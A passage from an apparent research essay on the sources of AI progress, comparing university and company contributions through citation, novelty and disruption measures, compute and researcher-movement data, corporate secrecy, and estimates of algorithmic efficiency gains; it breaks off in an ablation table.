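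AI's influence on neuroscience has been studied in more detail. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, analysed about 856,000 papers from 421 neuroscience journals. Only 3% had AI terms in the title or abstract, though the share rose to about 10% by 2019. Researchers working on AI in neuroscience had become increasingly separate from other neuroscientists, and since the 1990s had drawn mainly on the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, found that the work was concentrated around neurodegenerative disease and that methods rarely passed from one branch of neuroscience to another. Both studies leave out conference papers, where much AI research appears. They still suggest that the people best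 placed to bring ideas from neuroscience into AI are a small group with few ties to other neuroscientists, which is a practical problem for NeuroAI.

The most direct attempt to measure the link between neuroscience and AI is the analysis "Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI", listed with two commentaries in The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence* section. One commentary argues that neuroscience has a substantial footprint in AI because the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising. That number can rise even if neuroscience's share of AI is shrinking. For example, if brain-inspired work fell from 5% of 1,000 papers to 1% of 50,000, the number of papers would still rise from 50 to 500. The count is a better guide to how many brain-inspired ideas people are trying, while the share is a better guide to how much the rest of the field depends on them.

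The other commentary, as The Transmitter summarises it, argues that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence because people carry ideas between fields. Some researchers' backgrounds support this. Rumelhart was a psychologist, Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and Hassabis wrote a doctoral thesis on memory and imagination. Citations also tend to stop at the most recent useful source, so someone who builds a convolutional network today will cite another network rather than the experiments on cat vision that influenced the early designs. But reference lists can also exaggerate neuroscience's influence. DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper cites research on the hippocampus in connection with experience replay, although Lin had introduced the technique to avoid wasting data.

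## Citation studies comparing university and company papers

In citation studies, company papers consistently get more citations than university papers. There is some evidence that university papers are more novel, though the gap is small on a newer measure. Whether companies or universities do more disruptive work is still unknown, because the standard measure of disruption is unreliable.

### How the measures work

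The disruption index is an attempt to measure whether a paper changed the direction of research, which a citation count can't show. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed it for patents, and other researchers then applied it to papers. The reasoning is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, people will cite the paper and stop citing what it built on. The index sorts later papers into three groups:

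- nf is the number that cite the paper but none of its references
- nb is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- nk is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The index is (nf − nb)/(nf + nb + nk). If the three groups contain 6, 2 and 4 papers, it is (6 − 2)/12 = 0.33. The highest possible score is 1, which means that nobody who cited the paper also cited its predecessors. The lowest is −1, which means that everyone who cited the paper also cited a predecessor.

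Atypicality measures how unusual a paper's reference list is. Researchers take every pair of journals or conferences that the paper cites, so a paper with references from 20 venues has 190 pairs. For each pair, they compare how often papers in general cite the two venues together with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. They divide the difference by the standard deviation across the shuffles to get a z-score. If a pair occurs 10 times when chance would produce 40, with a standard deviation of 5, its z-score is (10 − 40)/5 = −6, which is very unusual. The paper's atypicality depends on the most unusual tenth of its pairs, and its conventionality on the median pair. Studies often treat high atypicality as a sign of novelty, on the theory that new ideas come from combining distant areas of knowledge.

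### The largest comparison of universities and companies

Liang and colleagues applied these measures to papers from the main AI conferences between 1995 and 2020, grouping them by whether the team was all university, all company or mixed. Company papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than university papers to be among the 10% most cited in the five years after publication. Company papers also had a 42% higher average disruption index. University papers scored higher on novelty, with a median atypicality 2.8 times that of company papers in 2020. Liang and colleagues also examined 173 notable language and vision models and found that companies produced 25 of the leading ones in 2022, while universities produced 2, partly because companies can pay for more compute.

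Simple comparisons like these could be misleading if, for example, companies hire famous authors or work in subjects where papers generally get more citations. Liang and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models that account for the subfield, the year, the size of the team, how long its members had been publishing, and how often they had been cited. The table shows each team type's estimated effect. The citation figures are on a logarithmic scale, and higher novelty figures mean more unusual references.

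| Team type | Citations, no controls | Citations, all controls | Novelty, no controls | Novelty, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | −0.225 | −0.170 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Company | 0.038 | 0.014 | −15.6 | −11.5 |
| Mixed | 0.263 | 0.156 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

With all the controls, the gap between companies and universities in the logarithm of citations is 0.184. If the logarithms are natural, company papers got about 20% more citations in their first three years than comparable university papers. The larger figure of 74% refers only to the chance of being among the most cited papers.

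With the controls, the novelty gap shrinks only from 26 to 21. But the subfield matters more than the type of team. In the same model, robotics scores 24 and language processing −22, a difference of 46. This may be because language researchers mostly cite a few conferences of their own, while roboticists also need work on mechanics, vision and control. That seems likelier than robotics having had so many more new ideas than the field that produced the transformer. Similar differences in citing habits between universities and companies within each subfield may explain part of the novelty gap.

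The paper's text and table give different results for the novelty model without controls. According to the text, mixed teams are the most novel in that model, followed by university teams, and universities take the lead only after allowing for team size. In the table, universities are already well ahead of mixed teams without controls. The universities' lead over mixed teams therefore depends on a statistical adjustment only if the text is right. Companies come last in either case, so the error doesn't affect the main comparison, but it makes the claims about mixed teams less secure. Also, according to one passage in the text, mixed teams' lead in citations disappears once the model includes team size and field, but in the table it only falls by about a third.

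The disruption result is the weakest of the three. Liang and colleagues do not report it with controls. They give p < 0.001, but their t-statistic of 2.75 corresponds to about 0.006. The result is still unlikely to be chance, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. Most papers have a disruption index close to zero, so a difference of about 40% could mean averages of 0.010 and 0.014, for example.

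In the study, the results for mixed teams depended on who led them. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. Mixed teams with company researchers in both positions had the most citations and the highest disruption index, much like all-company teams. Those with university researchers in both positions had fewer citations and more unusual references, much like all-university teams. When the two positions were split, novelty depended on the last author's sector. Teams with a company first author and a university last author had the most atypical references of all, while teams with the reverse were fairly conventional. This suggests that the senior author's research culture matters more than having a partner from the other sector, although the pattern may also reflect which projects senior researchers choose for partnerships.

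### Do universities supply novelty and companies impact?

Unusual references are a poor guide to new ideas, so they don't show that universities have the new ideas and companies make them influential. The ten papers that Liang and colleagues list as having the most atypical references include a system that recommends crops using an existing Google image network, a model for predicting hydrological data, and a guide to software malpractice for technology companies. These papers combine distant subjects, but none presents a new idea about how to build AI. The transformer paper, by contrast, cites almost nothing but work on neural networks and language, so its references give little sign of how much it would change the field.

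The list of the most disruptive papers is much better. The transformer is third, and an early paper on word2vec is seventh. But Adam, a rule for updating a network's weights, is first, and the PyTorch software is fifth. People who train a network with Adam routinely cite the Adam paper and have no reason to cite the older rules it built on. This gives it a very high disruption index whether or not it changed what anyone was trying to do. Popular tools will score well on this measure, and companies release many of them.

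Averages are also the wrong measure if progress depends on a few exceptional papers. If one sector published 10,000 slightly unusual papers and the other published 1,000 ordinary ones plus the transformer paper, the first would have the higher average novelty, but that would not show which sector contributed more.

The study's data are old, which limits what it can show about the present. Because the citation measure needs five years of data, the 74% figure comes from papers published two years before the transformer. The novelty data end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released and the leading American companies became more guarded about their methods. Company papers are now an even less complete record of company research. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that about 1,000 fewer AI papers appear each year because researchers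 who move to top firms publish less.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that most company researchers trained at universities. The typical junior author on an all-company paper had published their first paper more than five years earlier, compared with about three years for a junior author on an all-university paper. The company author had probably spent some of that time on a doctorate.

One way around this is to follow the same people as they change jobs. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues did this in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) and found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move from a university to a company. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on disruption, adds that the study covered 143,000 researchers and that their work also became less disruptive. The finding on novelty agrees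 with that of Liang and colleagues, but the findings on citations and disruption are the opposite of theirs. Both studies could be right if companies hire people who were already highly cited, and young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move. But people hired just after their best work will tend to do less well afterwards wherever they go, so moving to a company didn't necessarily cause the decline.

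### Newer comparisons

*Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* measures novelty from the text of papers instead of their references. It covers 17,783 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. The study used a language model to extract the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures mentioned in each paper, then estimated how far apart in meaning each pair of these items is. A paper's novelty is the share of its pairs that are among the 10% furthest apart.

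On this measure, the averages are 0.101 for universities, 0.099 for companies and 0.102 for mixed teams. After allowing for the number of authors and similar factors, the difference between universities and companies is no longer statistically significant. Universities keep a lead only among the most novel papers. Their papers have 23% higher odds of reaching the top tenth, so if 10% of company papers reached it, about 12% of university papers would. This difference is only marginally significant.

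The gap in novelty scores is wider in patents, where universities score 0.137 and companies 0.115. But fewer than 2% of the patents came from universities, so those may be an unusual selection. Companies' papers combined datasets with other items in more unusual ways, which is plausible given how much data companies have. Nobody has checked the scores against experts' judgements of which papers are novel. Still, the study weakens the case for a large novelty gap, at least in language processing, where many recent advances have happened.

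*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and coauthors, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences, grouping them by the funders they acknowledged rather than by their authors' employers. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those that acknowledged no funding. A paper written entirely inside a company may not acknowledge any funding, so the last group could include some company work. That would make it hard to estimate the citation gap between companies and universities from these figures.

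Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers disproportionately cite other industry-funded papers and cite newer work. Liang and colleagues found a similar "industry bubble" among papers by company authors, while university authors drew more evenly on both sectors. Liang and colleagues also mention that people may cite a paper from a large company because it seems more reliable. A company paper's high citation count is therefore partly a result of companies citing each other and of the company's name.

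*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to tracking ideas by looking for phrases in abstracts that pass from one paper to the papers that cite it. If a phrase appears in 30% of papers that cite an earlier paper containing it, but in only 1% of papers that don't, the ratio is 30. Multiplying this ratio by how common the phrase is gives its "meme score". The researchers then calculated how often authors repeated each phrase after citing a paper from a large technology company, a university or a mixed team.

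The phrases that spread most readily came about equally from the three groups, although papers from mixed teams had the most citations. This is evidence against the view that large companies dominate the spread of ideas simply because their papers are famous. But the method measures who passes a phrase on, and a phrase can spread without describing a new idea. An idea can also spread under several names, as backpropagation did in its many versions.

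### Problems with measuring disruption

Several recent tests suggest that the disruption index, which the comparisons above rely on, may not work. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) calculated it for 10.7 million papers in all fields and checked whether it picks out work that experts have honoured, such as papers associated with a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honoured paper ranks above a randomly chosen other one. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5. The disruption index averaged 0.47 over five kinds of honour, and the plain citation count averaged 0.95.

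The index did somewhat better on work associated with the Turing Award, at 0.63, and this was the only group where adding it to the citation count noticeably improved the result. That is mildly encouraging for its use in AI, but there were only 35 such papers. Zhou and colleagues also tested seven other versions of the index, and some came much closer to matching the citation count's performance. However, the best of them gave review articles, which summarise existing work, higher disruption scores than original research. The test favours citation counts, since prizes tend to go to famous work, and an honoured paper isn't always disruptive. Even so, a useful measure of disruption should do better than chance at finding honoured papers.

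There are two reasons for the poor results. The first is the length of reference lists. If the paper in the worked case above had also cited a popular textbook that 400 unrelated papers cite, nk would rise from 4 to 404 and the index would fall from 0.33 to 0.01, although the paper's content and influence would be the same. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this effect alone is enough to explain the decline that other researchers have found in the disruptiveness of science over time. The second reason is missing data, which can raise the index. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically gets the maximum score once anyone cites it. Liang and colleagues found that disruption in AI rose sharply after 2010 for every type of team. That could be a real change,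 but gaps in the citation records could produce the same pattern.

The second is simultaneous discovery. Imagine two papers that report the same breakthrough, and ten later papers that cite both and nothing older. Each of the two has an index of 1. If the first had cited the second, even in a footnote, all ten later papers would be citing both the first paper and one of its references, and the first paper's index would drop from 1 to −1. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that this had happened to several landmark papers in physics and other sciences.

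Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the disruption index with the embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM). A program follows random chains of citations and learns two lists of numbers for each paper, one for the work it built on and one for the work that followed. The greater the distance between the two lists, the more the paper shifted research away from earlier work. After accounting for citation counts, EDM helped predict which papers had won Nobel Prizes, while the disruption index did not.

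### What happened when Huang tested the measures on AI papers

Huang tested how well four measures picked out the most-cited 2% of all 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, counting only citations from other ICLR papers. ICLR is a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The measures were the disruption index, EDM, a version of EDM that ignores which paper cites which, and a score from 0 to 10 that a small OpenAI model gave each paper based on its title and abstract. EDM had an AUC of 0.83, the disruption index 0.60, the version of EDM without direction 0.49 and the language model's score 0.42.

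The measures barely agree. The language model's scores had almost no correlation with either EDM or the disruption index, so a paper that sounds disruptive often doesn't score as disruptive based on citations. Huang could calculate a disruption index for only 35% of the papers, and the values bunched near 0 and 1.

EDM's lead in finding the most cited papers is weak evidence that it measures disruption well, because disruption is supposed to be different from popularity and EDM's training gives extra weight to well-cited papers. EDM also misses important work. One of the main papers on diffusion models, which won an award at the conference in 2021, ranks at the 26th percentile because the papers that followed it stayed close to the work it had built on. The ranking of individual papers is also unstable. When Huang changed how many citation chains the program sampled and the order in which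 it processed them, the new ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the old one.

Huang also sorts papers into types of "catalyst", such as those that start a new topic or connect two existing ones. For topic-starting papers, the topic's share of submissions grew 7.6 times as much as it did for comparison papers. A large difference was guaranteed, though, because Huang counts a paper as starting a topic only if the topic's share at least doubles. About 22% of all submissions count as some kind of catalyst, far too many to all be conceptual advances.

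Huang also looked for simultaneous discoveries, which bear on how replaceable researchers are, and found them to be much rarer in AI than Kim and colleagues had found in physics. After filtering, only four candidate pairs were on the same topic. Huang suggests that researchers post their work online so quickly that the second team usually sees the first team's paper and cites it. If so, independent discovery may be as common in AI as Merton thought it was elsewhere, but in citation records the second team will appear to have followed the first.

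Huang did not compare universities with companies, so the study can't show that Liang and colleagues were wrong about which sector is more disruptive, but it does show that the answer could change with the choice of measure. Together with the results of Zhou and colleagues, it leaves little reason to rely on the 42% figure. The companies' lead in citations is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the disruption index and other studies have found something similar. University papers do have more unusual reference lists, but it is doubtful that this reflects newer ideas, because the gap is small when researchers use the papers' text instead.

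### Peer review as a predictor of influence

Huang found no sign that reviewers can recognise an important paper when they first read it, at least as measured by EDM, so review scores may not offer a way round the problems with citations. Among accepted papers, the correlation between the average review score and EDM was −0.003. Accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average EDM, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the top tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. However, rejected papers get an EDM score only if they appear in the citation network, which probably leaves out many of the weakest.

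Reviewers do somewhat better at predicting ordinary citations. Among the rejected papers that Huang could trace elsewhere, those that narrowly missed acceptance later had a median of about 9 citations, and clear rejections had about 5. In *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), David Tran and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.46 between review scores and citation rates for papers submitted to ICLR in 2020. But acceptance itself brings a paper readers, and when they analyzed the groups separately, the correlation fell to 0.17 for accepted posters and 0.22 for rejected papers.

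Later data are similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation between review scores and citations of about 0.15 for papers accepted at ICLR and 0.09 to 0.10 for those accepted at NeurIPS, another leading conference. A correlation of 0.15 means that review scores account for only about 2% of the variation in citations. These figures probably understate reviewers' ability a little, because they leave out the papers that reviewers rejected.

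Part of the trouble is that reviewers disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, found no significant correlation between the accepted papers' quality scores and their citations. Reviewers may also be judging something other than a paper's likely influence, such as whether its experiments are sound.

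Huang found that, relative to EDM, reviewers gave high scores to papers on fashionable topics, such as diffusion models and text-to-video generation, and low scores to papers on less common ones, such as quantum machine learning. Papers that connected separate topics also scored relatively low. EDM has its own faults, so these findings are only suggestive, but they are a reason for concern about ideas that begin outside the mainstream, where neural networks remained for decades. Such scoring may also add to any narrowing of research topics.

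Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, found that a paper's early citations predict its later citations better than which conference or journal published it. Early citations come too late for a funder deciding whether to support the work, and they would have helped little with an idea like the LSTM, which took more than a decade to catch on.

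## Counts of models, computing power and researchers

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, have far more computing power than universities and hire many university researchers. Counts of models, chips and staff are more reliable than disruption scores, but they measure the ability to build large systems and don't show where the ideas came from.

### Who builds notable models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities jointly made five, other organisations made two, and a university made one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

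The figures come from a database that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it has more than 5,000 citations
- it cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars) or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million people use it each month
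- it was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest
- it has similar historical significance, or Epoch's staff judge it equally notable for some other reason

Whether a model meets the conditions on cost and users depends mostly on how much money the organisation has, and the cost threshold rises with company spending. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. Universities have a better chance of qualifying through citations or historical significance, but those take years to build up. The investment firm BOND (2025) reprinted a warning from the previous year's index that a count of zero academic models means only that Epoch has not identified any. The count for a recent year therefore probably understates what universities did.

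Epoch also counts only trained models. It includes an early learning machine that Minsky built, but excludes his thesis on the theory behind such machines. It also excludes a paper on scaling laws in board games, because the models were small and the paper did not attempt record results. Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation would not count under these rules either.

These counts can also hide joint work between companies and universities. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each, so a paper with eight company authors and two university authors counts as company work.

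By contrast, Stanford HAI found that academic institutions produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as companies' share of notable models grew. Company research may have become less influential, or companies may have stopped publishing their best work.

### How companies took the lead

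Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the earlier part of this shift in a 2023 paper, which Eastwood summarised for MIT's business school in *Study*. Companies made 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI doctorates from North American universities went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. On 20 standard tests, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020.

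The 96% figure is the weakest evidence about where ideas come from. Ahmed and colleagues took the ten models with the most weights each year, which almost guarantees a list of the richest organisations. The test results are better evidence, because a small team with a clever method could in principle score highest. Liang and colleagues' count of language and vision models, mentioned earlier, shows the same trend.

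Graduates may since have shifted from industry towards academia. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry. The summary gives no percentage to compare with the earlier 70%, so the size of the change is unclear.

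### Pay and job moves

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on researchers' careers. The University of Chicago and US Census Bureau study matched people who had published AI papers to confidential records of employment and pay. It followed 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021, including those who stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

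"Industry" here means almost any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. Anyone whose papers are mostly in AI or a related field counts as an AI researcher from their first paper onwards, even if they now write ordinary software. About two-thirds of these researchers worked in industry, but they produced only about a third of the papers, and some had probably left research.

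Pay rose most for the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, an industry researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Pay at the same percentile in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from about $0.3 million to $1.5 million. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because the sample came to include more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

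These figures leave out unexercised share options and end before ChatGPT's release. In June 2025 a New York University professor told Fortune (2025) that companies were offering "millions of dollars for full-time commitment", and that joint posts at companies and universities had declined as a result. Other professors had seen no change.

In the Chicago data, the share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Researchers under 40 were the most likely to leave, and their rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

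After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, the share of young researchers moving to large, established firms each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other firms stayed flat. This category included only firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, may have entered it just as the rise began, so some of the increase could come from the definition. Facebook, founded in 2004, was probably outside the category throughout.

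Akcigit and colleagues also compared the output of researchers who moved to industry with that of researchers who moved between universities, since both groups had chosen to change jobs. Three years later, the industry group's papers per year had fallen by about 65% relative to the university group's, and their patents had increased more than sixfold. Patents started from a low base, though, and the chance of having any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

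People who want to stop publishing may be more likely to choose industry, so the job may not explain the whole drop in publishing. Researchers who publish less after moving may also have just as many ideas as before, which a count of papers would not show.

### Computing power at universities

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 10% of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware, apparently based on the same survey. These numbers are rough because the survey covered only about 50 researchers.

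Four chips are enough for some important experiments but far too few for others. Four of the cards used to train the larger version of the original transformer could have done it in a week. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations (6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens). A good modern chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so four of them would need more than six years, even if the model fitted in their memory. The leading models of 2026 are much larger still.

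Public money has not closed this gap. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about what Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Allen and Taufer report that NAIRR, the government's pilot scheme for sharing AI resources, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

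Access to computing power is also uneven among universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive ones used about three-quarters of the computing time on US national systems. The Foundation's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants. This change probably favours large projects over the small, unfashionable kind that kept neural network research going before 2012.

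Companies also let academics use their finished models, and *After the Award* (2026) lists schemes from Anthropic and OpenAI. This access helps academics study how a model behaves, but it rarely lets them change how the model is trained, which is how most conceptual advances would be tested.

### What companies no longer publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some papers and now required researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine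 us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." All three articles repeat a single newspaper story, but other evidence also shows developers withholding information. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. For several of their most expensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training.

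Startups publish even less. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许悦, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis's team at Stanford of all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation above $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Together, the companies published about 0.1% of all AI papers in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the group's citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

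The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many of these companies describe their work. It therefore measures where they publish better than how much they discover. Muon, the rule for updating weights, first appeared in a blog post.

Commercial incentives explain much of the secrecy. Ahmed, quoted in the same article, contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where patents protect a published discovery. AI companies often gain little by disclosing theirs. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid Google for it, according to another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla.

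Stan reported in October 2026, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish about them because they were worried about trade secrets.

By November 2026 both companies had stronger models that they had not released, according to the Chinese business news service 第一财经, in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026). Both said that safety measures might slow their releases. The article also reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published for the first time some of the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Outsiders can use these figures to track progress, but not to tell which ideas produced it.

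### How secrecy distorts the record

A short embargo probably makes little difference to who gets credit for an idea. Clancy uses an illustrative 10% annual chance that somebody else publishes an important idea. At that rate, the chance of this happening during a six-month embargo is 1 − 0.9^0.5, or about 5%. If a company kept the idea secret for five years, the chance would be 41%, and it could be much higher in a crowded field. Another group that published the idea in that time would be on record as the first to state it, and if nobody else found the idea, it would be missing from the record.

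Companies have the most reason to hide their most valuable ideas, so their published papers are probably not a fair sample of their research. This makes their work look less plentiful and less original than it is. Relying on published papers also favours companies that publish, such as DeepSeek, over those that found the same method first and kept it secret.

Secrecy can also make companies look more inventive than they are, because it hides borrowing. If OpenAI built o1 on Stanford's STaR, for example, Stanford loses the credit. So we can't correct for secrecy simply by adding missing ideas to the companies' total.

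### Whether discovery now requires large systems

Thompson has argued that AI research doesn't divide as neatly as drug research. Universities can identify a new drug target at a reasonable cost and leave companies to pay for the trials. With AI, Thompson told Eastwood, "you can't break it apart in an easy way", because developers have to build each new function of a system like ChatGPT on top of the whole existing model. If so, people without access to such a model can't do some of the basic research. Some methods also help only at large scale, so researchers who tested them only in small experiments would wrongly reject them.

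More computing power lets researchers test more ideas, as well as run larger experiments. Suppose that one in fifty new ideas works and that each test takes eight chips for a day. Finding one that works would take 400 chip-days on average. A university group with four chips would need 100 days, while a company that can spare 800 chips would need half a day. To keep up, the university group would have to be much better at choosing ideas.

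But several important ideas needed very little compute. The Montreal group trained its best attention model on one graphics card, and Stanford published DPO in 2023, when companies already dominated the building of large models. DPO and STaR started from language models that other people had trained and released. Universities can still do this, since models with freely usable weights were the second most common kind of notable release in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

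Cheaper models can also perform nearly as well as expensive ones. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has nearly 90 times as many weights as Olmo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, but the two get similar results on several tests. The institute achieved this largely by choosing and cleaning the training data more carefully. But most university groups still can't train a model with 32 billion weights, as Olmo has, and matching another model on a few tests doesn't require a conceptual advance.

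Studies of compute and published research support neither side strongly. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to get more citations, but compute wasn't strongly related to whether the research was academic or industrial. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about language-processing papers. Both studies rely on published papers, so they miss the large company experiments that matter most to Thompson's argument. Citations are also a poor measure of new ideas, as the previous section showed.

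In the case histories since 2013, large systems mattered more for proving that an idea works than for stating it. University researchers with a new design may now have to wait years for a company to test it at full scale, as happened with state-space models.

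## Experiments measuring which ideas improved language models

The count of ideas in the case histories gave DPO the same weight as the transformer. Experiments can compare the importance of ideas more directly. The best experimental evidence suggests that two ideas, both from company laboratories, account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency up to 2023. One of them, the transformer, appears to improve efficiency far more in large models than in small ones. The size of these effects is very uncertain.

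### Compute-equivalent gains and ablations

If a new method reaches the same error as an old one with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. More generally, if the old method uses compute C and the new one needs C/f(C) to match it, the gain is f(C). The gain can vary with C because a method may help more in larger training runs.

Researchers usually measure a component's gain with an ablation. They remove the component from a working model, or replace it with an older one, then retrain the model and see how much performance it loses. If the full model needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain error and the altered model needs 15, the component's gain is a factor of 1.5 for that model at that size.

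### The estimate of 22,000

The best-known estimate of total progress, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is based on published results rather than ablations. The paper uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of news text. It fits a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as multiplying the model's size and data by a fixed amount. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve 14.4 times in 9.6 years, a reduction of about 22,000-fold.

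Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. It covered 2014 to 2023, although later papers often give 2012 as the start. No pair of models in the data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also warned that their method could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

Whitfill then pointed out a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality some have better methods than others, and developers may choose how much data to use based on how good their methods are. The formula overstates progress if developers with better methods use less data, and understates it if they use more. In one set of simulations with a moderate correlation between data use and the quality of methods, the formula's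 estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93% a year when true progress was 45%.

Whitfill's rough calculation suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that hold methods fixed, error falls with data with an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Because the estimated rate is divided by this exponent, it could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill treats the calculation as a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons, such as model size.

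In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that this may be a "devastating rebuttal". The article also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the original code. Fixing the bug made little difference, but updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the estimate, as a gain of roughly two to six times a year.

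### Testing the ideas one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas accounted for the factor of 22,000. The team, mostly at MIT, took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million weights and replaced its components with older ones. For each version, they adjusted the learning rate (the step size in training) and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Models with that loss are very weak, about as uncertain of the next token as if they were choosing among 200 equally likely ones (e^5.3 ≈ 200).

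| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling numbers to a steady range) before each layer's main calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
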